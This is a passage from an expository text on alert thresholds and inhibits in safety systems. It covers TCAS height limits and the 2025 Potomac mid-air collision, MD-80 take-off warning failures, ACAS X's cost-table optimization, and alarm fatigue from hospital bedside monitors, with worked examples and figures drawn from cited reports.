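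As C_M approaches zero, the required likelihood ratio grows without limit. If the commanded manoeuvre is more dangerous than the hazard, C_M is negative and no evidence can justify the alert. Inhibiting the alert is equivalent to setting its threshold at infinity. For example, a crew 300 feet above the ground that obeyed an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute would hit the ground in 12 seconds.

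### One system in two phases of flight

Suppose that half of the imaginary system's million encounters happen in cruise and half on the approach to landing. Cruise has 95 of the 100 hazards. The approach has five, because most aircraft the system tracks there are parked near the runway. The system has the same H and F in both phases.

| | Cruise | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 500,000 | 500,000 |
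| Hazards | 95 | 5 |
| True alerts | 94 | 5 |
| False alerts | 4,999 | 5,000 |
| PPV | 1.8% | 0.1% |

With the same evidence, the chance of a hazard is therefore 1 in 54 in cruise and about 1 in 1,000 on approach. The next table shows how the best threshold changes, starting from a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alert.

| Phase and costs | Best threshold | Hazards detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
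| Cruise | 2.68 | 93 of 95 | 1,800 |
| Approach, same costs | 3.32 | 4.5 of 5 | 230 |
| Approach, false alerts ten times as harmful | 3.81 | 4.0 of 5 | 35 |
| Approach, and alerts also avert only a tenth as much harm | 4.31 | 3.2 of 5 | 4 |

Under the normal model, the best rule for the last row is still a high threshold rather than an inhibit. Under the logistic model, the last row requires a ratio of 10,000, but the system's maximum is 9,801, so the best rule would be to suppress every alert.

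### What designers suppress

Many airliners suppress less urgent cautions during the take-off roll. A crew that sees a minor fault at high speed might abandon the take-off with too little runway left, and an alert about the same fault is usually almost as useful once the aircraft is safely airborne. The original terrain warning system similarly uses gear and flap positions to recognize a landing.

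TCAS inhibits its alerts in stages as an aircraft nears the ground. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists the heights of these stages, each of which can vary by 100 feet.

| Height above ground (feet) | What TCAS no longer issues below it |
|---|---|
| 1,450 | Instructions to increase a descent |
| 1,100 | Instructions to descend |
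| 1,000 | Any resolution advisory |
| 500 | Spoken traffic advisories |

As an aircraft descends, the collision avoidance system inhibits the most dangerous instructions first. An aircraft at 1,450 feet that descended at 2,500 feet per minute would reach the ground in about 35 seconds. The thresholds vary by 100 feet either way, depending on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. Resolution advisories stop at 900 feet in a descent and resume at 1,100 feet in a climb, which prevents them from switching on and off repeatedly when an aircraft flies level near 1,000 feet.

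TCAS also has sensitivity levels, which change its alerting times in steps with altitude. It alerts later at lower altitudes because normal traffic is denser there. Below 900 feet in a descent, it gives a traffic advisory when the other aircraft is about 20 seconds from its closest approach or 0.3 nautical miles away, whichever comes first.

### When two alerts compete

An inhibit can also determine which of two systems alerts the crew. *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) considers pairs of systems that monitor the same kind of hazard. Both can run at once, as GPWS and EGPWS did, but if only one alerts, the pilot has to decide which to trust. Alternatively, a specialized warning for parallel approaches could replace TCAS once the approach begins. The two could also divide the traffic, with the specialized system monitoring the aircraft on the neighbouring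 approach and TCAS monitoring the rest.

Any handover between systems can confuse the crew. If TCAS alerts just before the handover and the new system then rates the same aircraft as harmless, the crew gets contradictory information within seconds. Telling the crew which system is active would help, but would add another display to monitor. Kuchar noted that little data existed on how serious these problems would be.

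Two alerting systems can also give conflicting instructions. A crew might have to make a climbing turn away from a neighbouring aircraft just as TCAS tells it to climb to avoid a different one. TCAS calculates its clearance for a climb without a turn, so climbing while turning may not leave enough vertical space. One way to avoid this is to let only one system give commands while the other describes the situation. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS selects the strongest instruction when several aircraft require manoeuvres in the same direction, and applies further fixed rules when the directions differ.

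Kuchar's paper does not cover priority between alerts for different hazards, such as an engine fire and nearby terrain. The cost rule suggests ranking these alerts by the probability that each hazard is real, multiplied by the harm that obeying the alert would prevent. If a terrain warning has a PPV of 12%, a traffic warning has a PPV of 1%, and both accidents would be equally bad, terrain should come first, as it does in airliners. If false satellite positions reduced the terrain warning's PPV to 0.5%, the order should reverse, but a fixed priority would still put terrain first.

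### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet about to land, collided over the Potomac River at about 278 feet. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory, because the jet was below 900 feet.

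The spoken advisory was "Traffic, traffic", which gives no location, and PSA had trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The pilots were busy with a circling approach in the dark and did not notice the helicopter until about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that they would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory and that doing so might have prevented the collision.

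The NTSB listed the limits of both aircraft's alerting equipment as a contributing factor, but the inhibit was not the main cause. The board blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on evidence of the risk. It also blamed the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and failings by the helicopter crew, the control tower and the Army.

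TCAS's inhibit heights reflect the technology available when its designers chose them. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wagner (2026) describes these heights as a trade-off to minimize nuisance alerts. Some of those alerts occurred when aircraft waiting on the ground to depart triggered resolution advisories in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the inhibit heights to take advantage of this. If 450,000 of the imaginary system's 500,000 approach encounters were with parked aircraft and it could ignore them, its PPV on approach would rise from 0.1% to 1%, the same as in the original example.

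MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident for the NTSB with different equipment, running each version at least 100 times with varying surveillance errors. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but began to follow an initial resolution advisory after five seconds.

| Equipment | Reduction in the risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
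| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Present TCAS on the jet, draft ACAS Xr on the helicopter | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for airliners, and ACAS Xr is the version for helicopters. With its standard inhibits, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still would not have given a resolution advisory.

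Simulations of a single fatal encounter can't show how many extra advisories crews would get on ordinary landings, but the NTSB's radar data give a rough idea. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an airplane 348 times, including the collision. A system that alerted on exactly those encounters would have had a PPV of about 0.3%. By the cost rule, it would be worth having if a missed collision were more than about 350 times as bad as an unneeded advisory. That is probably the case, since the collision killed 67 people and an unneeded advisory leads to a broken-off landing.

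That calculation makes the alert look better than it would be in practice, because a real system would also alert in some encounters that ended farther apart. There were 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, and alerting on all of them would be worthwhile only if a collision were about 4,000 times as bad as an unneeded advisory. One collision is also too little data to estimate a rate well. In addition, a jet that suddenly climbs near a busy airport may fly into the path of other traffic.

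Reliable alerting would have been difficult on this route even with a better system, because a helicopter flying along the eastern shoreline at the maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. A permitted pass and a collision course therefore produce similar evidence, which lowers d′ whatever the threshold. In March 2025 the FAA addressed the hazard directly by removing that section of the route.

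An inhibit can also mislead a crew that doesn't know about it. NTSB investigators asked five PSA pilots about the height below which TCAS suppresses resolution advisories, and only one answered correctly. In the approach example, the absence of an alert from a working system lowers the probability of a hazard from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million. If the system is inhibited, the probability stays at 1 in 100,000, but a pilot who doesn't know about the inhibit may be just as reassured.

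### When the aircraft senses the wrong context

An inhibit adds a second way to miss a hazard, because the system can apply it at the wrong time. The take-off warning on the MD-80 family of jets sounds if the crew starts to take off with the flaps and slats, which provide extra lift at low speed, set incorrectly. The warning works only when switches in the nose gear and a set of electrical relays indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. If a relay loses power, the equipment connected to it behaves as if the aircraft were flying.

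On 5 June 2007, an MD-83 with 146 people on board took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted, and no warning sounded. *Report IN-022/2007* (2009), by Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, traced the missing warning to an open circuit breaker, which had kept the aircraft in flight mode since a maintenance check in Madrid the night before. Mechanics there routinely opened that breaker to test the strobe lights. After takeoff, the aircraft rolled 63° to the right and 60° to the left before the crew regained control and returned safely.

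The open breaker had also caused several fault indications in the cockpit, on this flight and the one before. The copilot tried to reset them without looking for the cause. The crew also skipped the take-off warning test, which would have failed.

Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82, crashed on take-off from Madrid in August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official report, the pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, and the take-off warning gave no alert. The reason the warning gave no alert is less certain than at Lanzarote, and the accident summary *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* says that investigators could not reliably establish it.

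The evidence points to a relay that controlled both the take-off warning and the heater of an air-temperature probe, which should run only in flight. The crew had already returned to the gate once because of a fault in the probe's heating. La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people* quotes the provisional report as saying that the probe reached 104°C on the ground and that this and the silent warning "could be related" to a relay fault. Many earlier take-off warning failures in the world's MD-80 fleet had also involved faults in the probe's heating. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the flight recorder logged the nose-gear sensor's change from ground to air at take-off, so the sensor seems to have worked and any failure was probably further along the circuit.

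If the relay did fail, it may have contributed to the accident both by silencing the warning and by causing the crew to return to the gate. When they taxied out again after an hour's delay, they skipped checklist items and did not set the flaps. Suppose that crews forget the flaps once in 100,000 take-offs and the relay fails once in 10,000. The two would coincide once in a billion take-offs if they were independent, but once in 10 million if the disruption from a relay fault made crews 100 times as likely to forget the flaps.

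These failures are also easy to overlook. Crews quickly report an inhibit that fails to switch on, because they hear unwanted alerts, but they may not notice one that is stuck on until they test the alert or need it. Designers can reduce this risk by checking the context against independent evidence. For example, an airliner moving at 30 knots is not flying, even if its relays indicate that it is.

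### A hard cut-off or a graded cost

Designers can replace a hard cut-off with a weighting that counts false alerts more heavily as the aircraft gets lower, so that an alert near the ground needs stronger evidence. In the approach example, a false alert is ten times as harmful as in cruise, where it counts as 1. Keeping the cruise threshold would produce a total harm of about 18,400. A hard cut-off that suppresses every alert would reduce this to 5,000, from five missed hazards, and the graded weighting would reduce it to about 1,350 by setting the best threshold for the approach.

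Adjusting the threshold to the context also does less damage than inhibiting the alert when the aircraft senses the wrong context. If the imaginary system mistakenly used its approach threshold of 3.81 during cruise, it would still detect about 76 of the 95 hazards, whereas a mistaken inhibit would miss all of them.

A hard cut-off requires much less knowledge than a threshold that varies with context, which depends on estimates of the base rate and the harm from false alerts in each context. The varying threshold may also be hard to verify. With the threshold at 3.81, F should be about 0.00007, and confirming that it is no higher would take some 43,000 approach encounters without a false alert. An inhibited alert can't be false, so a cut-off needs no such test. A fixed height is also simple enough for crews to learn, although most of the PSA pilots hadn't learned it.

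ACAS X combines the two approaches. It adds penalties that discourage instructions to descend at low altitude, and it keeps the same hard limits on resolution advisories as TCAS. A hard limit makes sense for instructions to descend, because obeying them near the ground could be worse than ignoring the traffic. It is harder to justify for an instruction to climb or level off at 500 feet, which may give the crew a safe way out.

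The NTSB recommended that the FAA evaluate whether it could safely lower the inhibit heights in ACAS Xa, and require airlines to retrofit the change if so. Airlines could help by recording the alerts that a lower limit would produce on ordinary landings, without issuing them to pilots. A few months of records from busy airports would provide a count of false alerts, which the accident simulations could not.

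## ACAS X: collision alerts from probability models and cost tables

The height limits on TCAS advisories are among the many hand-written rules that determine when it alerts and what instructions it gives the crew. By 2009 those rules had become so hard to change that the FAA began formal research on a replacement, ACAS X. ACAS X estimates the future cost of each possible advisory, including no advisory, and chooses the option with the lowest cost.

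### How TCAS decides

TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines at their present speeds. It divides the distance between them by their closing speed to get the time until they meet, and divides their difference in altitude by the rate at which it is shrinking to get the time until they reach the same altitude. For example, two aircraft 5.2 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots would meet in 26 seconds. If the times and projected miss distances are below fixed limits for that altitude, TCAS issues an advisory.

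To choose the advisory, TCAS projects a climb and a descent, assuming in both cases that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves the greater vertical gap. It then selects the mildest instruction in that direction that provides the required gap. In an example from Katz and colleagues, that gap is 400 feet. Stopping the climb would not provide it but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS does not call for 2,500.

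Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews follow its advisories. But its straight-line projections fail when an aircraft changes course or a pilot responds late, and its designers had to add rules for uncertain tracks and for strengthening, weakening or reversing an advisory. Katz and colleagues list the fixed assumptions in TCAS's logic as a factor in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

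Each rule added to TCAS made the next change harder. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that the justification for some rules had been lost, and that a recent attempt to correct one part of the logic had unexpectedly affected other parts. According to Holland and colleagues, the latest version, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

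### An encounter as a series of decisions

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and costs. The probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include everything relevant about the past.

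For vertical advisories, the state has five variables:

- the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own
- one's own vertical speed
- the other aircraft's vertical speed
- the advisory already in force, if any
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

The last variable replaces a full description of the horizontal geometry, which vertical advisories cannot change. Without this shortcut, there would be too many states to compute. The time is uncertain because either aircraft may turn. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, describes an early prototype that calculates the probability of each possible time and uses those probabilities to average the costs.

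The prototype also models the unpredictability of aircraft and pilots. Each second, the other aircraft accelerates up or down by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. A pilot who receives a first advisory has a one-in-six chance of responding at once and the same chance in each later second, so the average delay is five seconds, as in TCAS. But about a third of these simulated pilots take longer than five seconds, and 13% take longer than ten.

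The prototype's costs are:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.000001 |

The tiny negative cost leads the system to end an advisory once the danger has passed. If the system had only one chance to alert, these costs would justify an advisory that reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. Katz and colleagues estimate that a near mid-air collision has less than a one in ten chance of being an actual collision. If only actual collisions did harm, the prototype's costs would imply that a collision is more than 1,000 times as bad as an alert.

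### Working backwards

The designers find the best action in every state by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment the aircraft pass and works back in time. Write J_k(s, a) for the expected total cost of taking action a in state s with k steps left, and making the best choices after that. Then

J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J_(k−1)(s′, a′).

C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the actions available in each one.

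A simplified encounter with two decisions can be solved by hand. Another aircraft is 400 feet above, and the two will pass in 16 seconds. The system can alert now or in eight seconds. In each eight-second step, the other aircraft moves 200 feet down with probability 1/4, stays level with probability 1/2 and moves 200 feet up with probability 1/4. An alert tells the crew to descend, and they immediately do so at 200 feet per step. Passing at the same altitude has a cost of 1, and an alert has a cost of 0.01.

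The calculation begins with the second decision, when one step remains:

| Other aircraft's height above | Cost of silence | Cost of telling the crew to descend | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 0.50 | 0.26 | Descend |
| 200 feet | 0.25 | 0.01 | Descend |
| 400 feet or more | 0 | 0.01 | Silence |

For example, if the other aircraft is 200 feet above, not alerting leads to a near collision whenever that aircraft moves down, which has a probability of 0.25. An alert to descend leaves a gap of at least 200 feet whatever the other aircraft does, so the only cost is that of the alert.

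These results determine the first decision. If the system stays silent while the other aircraft is 400 feet above, there is a 1/4 chance that the gap shrinks to 200 feet, where the best choice costs 0.01. Otherwise the gap will be at least 400 feet and the best choice will cost nothing. Staying silent therefore has an expected cost of 1/4 × 0.01, or 0.0025. An immediate alert costs 0.01, so the system should wait.

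A system that treated the first decision as final would alert. It would compare the cost of an alert with the probability of a near collision if nobody acted, which is 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.0625. Both policies prevent every near collision from this starting point, but the one that allows for a second decision alerts only a quarter as often.

Alerting at once is sometimes better than waiting. If the other aircraft starts 200 feet above, the cost is 0.07 for waiting and 0.01 for alerting at once. Waiting is also worse if the crew needs a whole step to respond, because an alert at the second decision would come too late to help. From 400 feet, the system should then alert at the first decision. If this crew's aircraft is at the same altitude as the other with one step left, the cost is 0.50 for silence and 0.51 for an alert, so the system should stay silent even though the chance of a near collision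 is 50%.

The optimized tables have the same two features. In the example that Katz and colleagues plot, the best action is no advisory when a collision is imminent and neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it. No advisory is also best when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still some distance apart, because waiting will show whether the other aircraft will pass above or below, and an early advisory might send the crew the wrong way.

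### What waiting is worth

In 2004, Winder and Kuchar tested the value of allowing for later decisions, using simulated encounters in which one aircraft descends towards another and is due to level off 1,000 feet above it. The descending aircraft initially has a 25% chance of failing to level off, and their system updates this probability as it observes the descent. Avoiding a collision without an alert scores 1.1, avoiding one with an alert scores 1, and a collision scores 0.

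They compared this system with one that used the same scores but treated the choice between alerting and staying silent as final, as on an SOC curve. In 10,000 simulated encounters in which the descending aircraft levelled off normally, the first system, which allowed for later decisions, never alerted, while the second alerted every time. But waiting carried some risk, as the first system had seven collisions in 10,000 alerts and the second had none.

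Winder and Kuchar then made the second system alert less readily, until both systems had the same share of unnecessary alerts. At that setting, collisions followed about 2% of the second system's alerts, compared with about 0.1% of the patient system's. The test favoured the patient system because the simulated aircraft followed the same probabilities that the designers had used to optimize it. Real aircraft would follow the model less closely.

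### Choosing an advisory in flight

The calculation takes place on the ground, and the aircraft carries the finished table of costs. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's more detailed prototype had about 1.75 million vertical states, and its table took 11.5 minutes to compute. Once a second in flight, the system looks up the cost of each advisory in the current state and selects the one with the lowest cost.

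Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports an example from Michael Castle, an engineer working on the system for the FAA. Staying silent has a cost of 0.8 and telling the crew to level off has a cost of 0.1, so the system issues the advisory. If a near collision costs 1 and the other costs are small, a cost of 0.8 for silence means that a near collision is very likely unless the system acts immediately. Such a large gap would be unusual when an advisory first appears, because a system that checks every second will normally alert as soon as the advisory's cost falls slightly below that of silence. In one encounter that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulated, the costs at the first alert were 0.044 for a descent, 0.046 for silence and 0.055 for a climb.

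The alert threshold is the point where the cost of not alerting equals the cost of the lowest-cost advisory. It therefore shifts with the aircraft's altitudes and vertical speeds, the time remaining and any advisory already in force. TCAS also varies its limits with altitude, but its designers set those limits by hand.

Sensor errors prevent the system from knowing the exact state. TCAS bases its decision on a single best estimate of each aircraft's position and speed. ACAS X instead gives each of a set of possible states a probability and uses these probabilities to weight the costs in the table. Suppose that one step remains in the simplified encounter, and that the other aircraft is 200 feet above with probability 0.7 and 200 feet below with probability 0.3. A descent costs 0.01 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, because it would bring the aircraft towards each other. The average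 is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for silence and 0.36 for a climb, so a descent is best. If the two positions are equally likely, a descent and a climb both cost 0.26, so silence is best at 0.25. With the original probabilities, a system that considered only the more likely position would put the cost of a descent at 0.01 instead of 0.16.

This averaging is an approximation because the costs in the table are calculated as if the system will know the exact state in every later second. They are therefore too low when an error persists, as errors in bearing often do.

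ACAS X adds some costs in flight because they depend on information that is not in the table. These "online costs" include the penalties on descents near the ground and penalties that stop two aircraft from choosing the same direction. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other aircraft then adds a large cost to every climb. When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X finds each advisory's worst outcome across all of them and selects the advisory whose worst outcome is least bad.

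### Nine rounds of tuning

The first versions of ACAS X were safe by the usual measure, but pilots would have found them unacceptable. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of changes to the costs over fifteen months, each followed by simulations. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to prevent a near collision. It also told crews to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54% more often than TCAS did.

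The developers raised the cost of a reversal and gave any second reversal an infinite cost. The first three versions also gave more climb and descend instructions than TCAS, although they gave fewer advisories overall, so the developers raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost that grows with the change in vertical speed the advisory requires. Later versions replaced many climb and descend instructions with instructions to level off or stay within a vertical speed limit.

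The final version in that series halved the near collisions that the system itself causes, and reduced the ones it fails to prevent by about two-thirds:

| Near mid-air collisions, as a share of those that would occur with no system | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Not prevented | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Caused by the system | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Total (the risk ratio) | 3.60% | 1.48% |

The total is 59% lower for ACAS X. It also gave 28% fewer disruptive advisories, meaning instructions to climb or descend, and 53% fewer advisories that required crossing altitudes. ACAS X achieved this with the same transponder measurements that TCAS uses. Because it reduced both alerts and near collisions, it is on a higher ROC curve than TCAS, not at a different point on the same curve.

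The paper gives two figures for the overall reduction in alerts, 59% in the abstract and summary table and 50% in the text of the results, and Holland and colleagues do not explain the difference. The higher figure fits better with the table's reductions of 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. If those three groups account for all the alerts, the overall reduction must lie between 52% and 64%. The text and the table also give different figures for reversals (68% and 65%) and for alerts when aircraft level off 1,000 feet apart (55% and 71%). Some of the numbers may come from different versions of the logic. With either overall figure, ACAS X gave roughly half as many alerts or fewer.

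Later results varied. In June 2014, Castle reported that the twelfth version gave 30% to 40% fewer resolution advisories than TCAS and 40% to 60% as many near collisions. This was the first version tuned with satellite-based position reports from other aircraft, and his figures were for a particular set of encounters, so the smaller reduction in alerts does not prove that the system had become worse. He also said that simulations suggested ACAS X could eventually be 10 to 20 times better than TCAS at avoiding near collisions, a far larger improvement than his own results showed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) gives a 59% lower collision risk and 25% fewer unnecessary disruptive alerts.

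### Did the developers tune the costs to get the answer they wanted?

The developers chose the costs largely for their effects on the system's behavior. For example, a second reversal has an infinite cost, which taken literally means that no risk of collision, however high, could justify one. This cost is a hand-written rule rather than a measurement of harm. The costs in ACAS X are therefore poor evidence of how anyone weighs collisions against unneeded alerts.

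This objection is weaker when applied to the system's performance, because the developers judged each version by outcomes that are meaningful without the costs, such as the number of near collisions and the number of advisories in normal operations. They required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, but did not apply that rule strictly. The final version strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS. Holland and colleagues accepted this because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it only if the gap between the aircraft keeps shrinking. TCAS often starts with a stronger advisory and then weakens it. In the simulations, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, while ACAS X did so 14 times.

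A more serious problem is that the developers used the same recorded encounters to tune the system and to report its alert rate. The set contained more than 100,000 encounters from 21 busy terminal areas, so a modest number of cost settings is unlikely to have overfitted it. However, the recordings came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they can show where ACAS X does not alert and TCAS did, but they provide little evidence of how often ACAS X alerts where TCAS did not. Holland and colleagues found no new areas of frequent alerts around New York, but this kind of data could easily have missed them. The developers also simulated common procedures separately, which provides a partial check.

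Tuning by outcomes also does not settle how regulators, airlines, pilots and manufacturers should balance safety against disruption. Katz and colleagues describe methods for inferring each group's preferred balance.

### How much depends on the models?

To estimate the risk of a near collision, the developers generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. The model captures how speed, altitude and changes of course vary together. They then simulated TCAS and ACAS X on the same encounters, with the same sensor errors and pilot responses. An error in the model could distort both systems' risk ratios, but it would affect the comparison between them less, unless it favoured one system.

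Absolute estimates of TCAS's benefit vary widely. A risk ratio of 3.60% is about a 28-fold reduction in risk, while Katz and colleagues cite estimates from eightfold to 62-fold, depending on whether the other aircraft also has TCAS and its crew obeys. Any single figure for the benefit of a collision warning therefore needs a description of the other aircraft.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested what happens when the model of the pilot is wrong. They optimized one version of their prototype for pilots who always respond after a fixed delay, and another for pilots with random delays. They then ran both versions and TCAS on half a million encounters with each kind of pilot. The table gives near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters.

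| Simulated pilots | Prototype optimized for random delays | Prototype optimized for fixed delays | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delays | 5.9 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| Random delays | 7.2 | 14.0 | 26.9 |

The version optimized for fixed delays had more than twice as many near collisions when the pilots' delays were random. The version that allowed for random delays did almost as well as the other when the pilots were punctual. Both outperformed TCAS in every case and alerted in 12% to 13% of encounters, compared with 48% for TCAS. The standard errors averaged about 10% of the estimates, so the difference between 5.9 and 5.8 is negligible. The simulations had no sensor errors, and the encounters came from a model that the same laboratory had built, so the prototype's lead over TCAS may be smaller in practice.

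The largest reduction in alerts may also apply mainly to the United States. ACAS X gave 67% fewer alerts when aircraft passed 500 feet apart under visual separation, the most common source of TCAS advisories in US terminal areas. Other countries rarely use that procedure. In Europe, alerts often occur as aircraft level off, so the benefit depends more on the 55% or 71% reduction in alerts during those encounters. The developers also checked safety with a European encounter model.

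An optimized table is also harder to inspect than a set of rules. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2010 that engineers might not be able to understand the logic directly and would need confidence in the method that produced it. The ACAS X developers plotted the chosen advisory for different altitudes and times, which made some faults easy to see, and examined hundreds of encounters. Researchers have since used automated searches to find the most likely ways for such systems to fail. These searches can find failures nobody thought to simulate, but only among the behaviours the model allows.

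### From simulation to service

Flight tests can check how the equipment works and how pilots respond to it, but they cannot measure collision risk. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests, all designed to keep the aircraft safely apart. They used the results to find faults and correct the simulations. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software.

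In 2015 Lincoln Laboratory expected the standards for ACAS Xa to appear in 2018 and the system to be installed afterwards in more than 30,000 airliners and cargo aircraft. By October 2025 the standards were complete, and the FAA had issued the order that manufacturers follow to get equipment approved, but Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the system that regulators require. Aircraft with ACAS X and aircraft with TCAS will fly in the same airspace for years, so ACAS X uses the same messages as TCAS to coordinate manoeuvres.

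Analysts will need a very long time to confirm the 59% reduction in collision risk from service records, because mid-air collisions between airliners are so rare. They could confirm the reduction in alerts much sooner, because both systems automatically broadcast every resolution advisory. To tell a 50% reduction from a 59% one, they would need to compare ACAS X flights with similar TCAS flights that produced several hundred advisories.

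## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

ACAS X combines all its evidence before it alerts a crew. The bedside monitors in most hospital research follow a simpler rule, closer to the fixed limits of TCAS. They continuously check each patient's vital signs against separate limits and sound an alarm whenever one is out of range.

Clinicians who hear too many alarms may respond more slowly or stop noticing them, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris et al., 2014) describes a death that brought the problem to public attention in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

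### How a bedside monitor alarms

A monitor in intensive care records the heart's electrical activity (the ECG) through electrodes on the chest. A sensor on the skin measures oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Many patients also have their breathing and blood pressure monitored. Software checks each number against its limits and searches the ECG for abnormal rhythms. These are some of the default settings at the University of California, San Francisco, where Drew and colleagues did their study:

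| Measurement | Condition for an alarm |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | Below 50 or above 130 beats per minute |
| Oxygen saturation | Below 90% |
| Arterial blood pressure | Below 90 or above 160 |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | No beat for about 5 to 6 seconds |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers) | Six or more such beats in a row, at 100 or more per minute |

The most serious alarms beep until someone silences them, while the least serious only display text.

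*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that manufacturers purposely choose alarm settings with low specificity, which means a high F. That is reasonable for any one limit, since a missed cardiac arrest can kill and a false alarm takes a few seconds of a nurse's time. But the false alarms add up across limits. If a monitor has ten limits and harmless readings cross each one in 1 minute out of 100, it gives 144 false alarms a day.

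### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Drew and colleagues stored every alarm from 77 beds in five adult intensive care units during March 2013. The 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms. They used all seven views of the heart that the electrodes provide, along with blood pressure, oxygen readings and medical records. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

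| Alarm | Number reviewed | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause in heartbeat | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |
| All six | 12,671 | 89% |

The 89% figure covers only the 0.5% of that month's alarms that were reviewed, and one patient produced 45% of those. That patient's heartbeats gave a weak signal in six of the seven views, so the software undercounted them. If all of that patient's alarms were false, about 20% of the other patients' alarms were true, compared with 11% of all reviewed alarms.

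Many of the true alarms also needed no treatment. The reviewers confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. About 13% of the ventricular tachycardia alarms were true, but only 0.3% met the guidelines for treatment. Those 12 alarms came from six patients, five of whom died.

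Drew and colleagues reviewed only events that had set off an alarm, so their data give a PPV but not the number of dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

### Do nurses respond more slowly?

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at a hospital in Philadelphia. The 210 hours of video included 5,070 alarms. The researchers called an alarm actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions rather than equipment, 13% in intensive care and 1% on the general ward were actionable.

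In intensive care, 95% of the heart-rate alarms were accurate, but only 1% were actionable. Because most were already accurate, better sensors would do little to raise the actionable share, but different alarm limits might.

The researchers then timed how long nurses took to reach or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same child had generated in the previous two hours.

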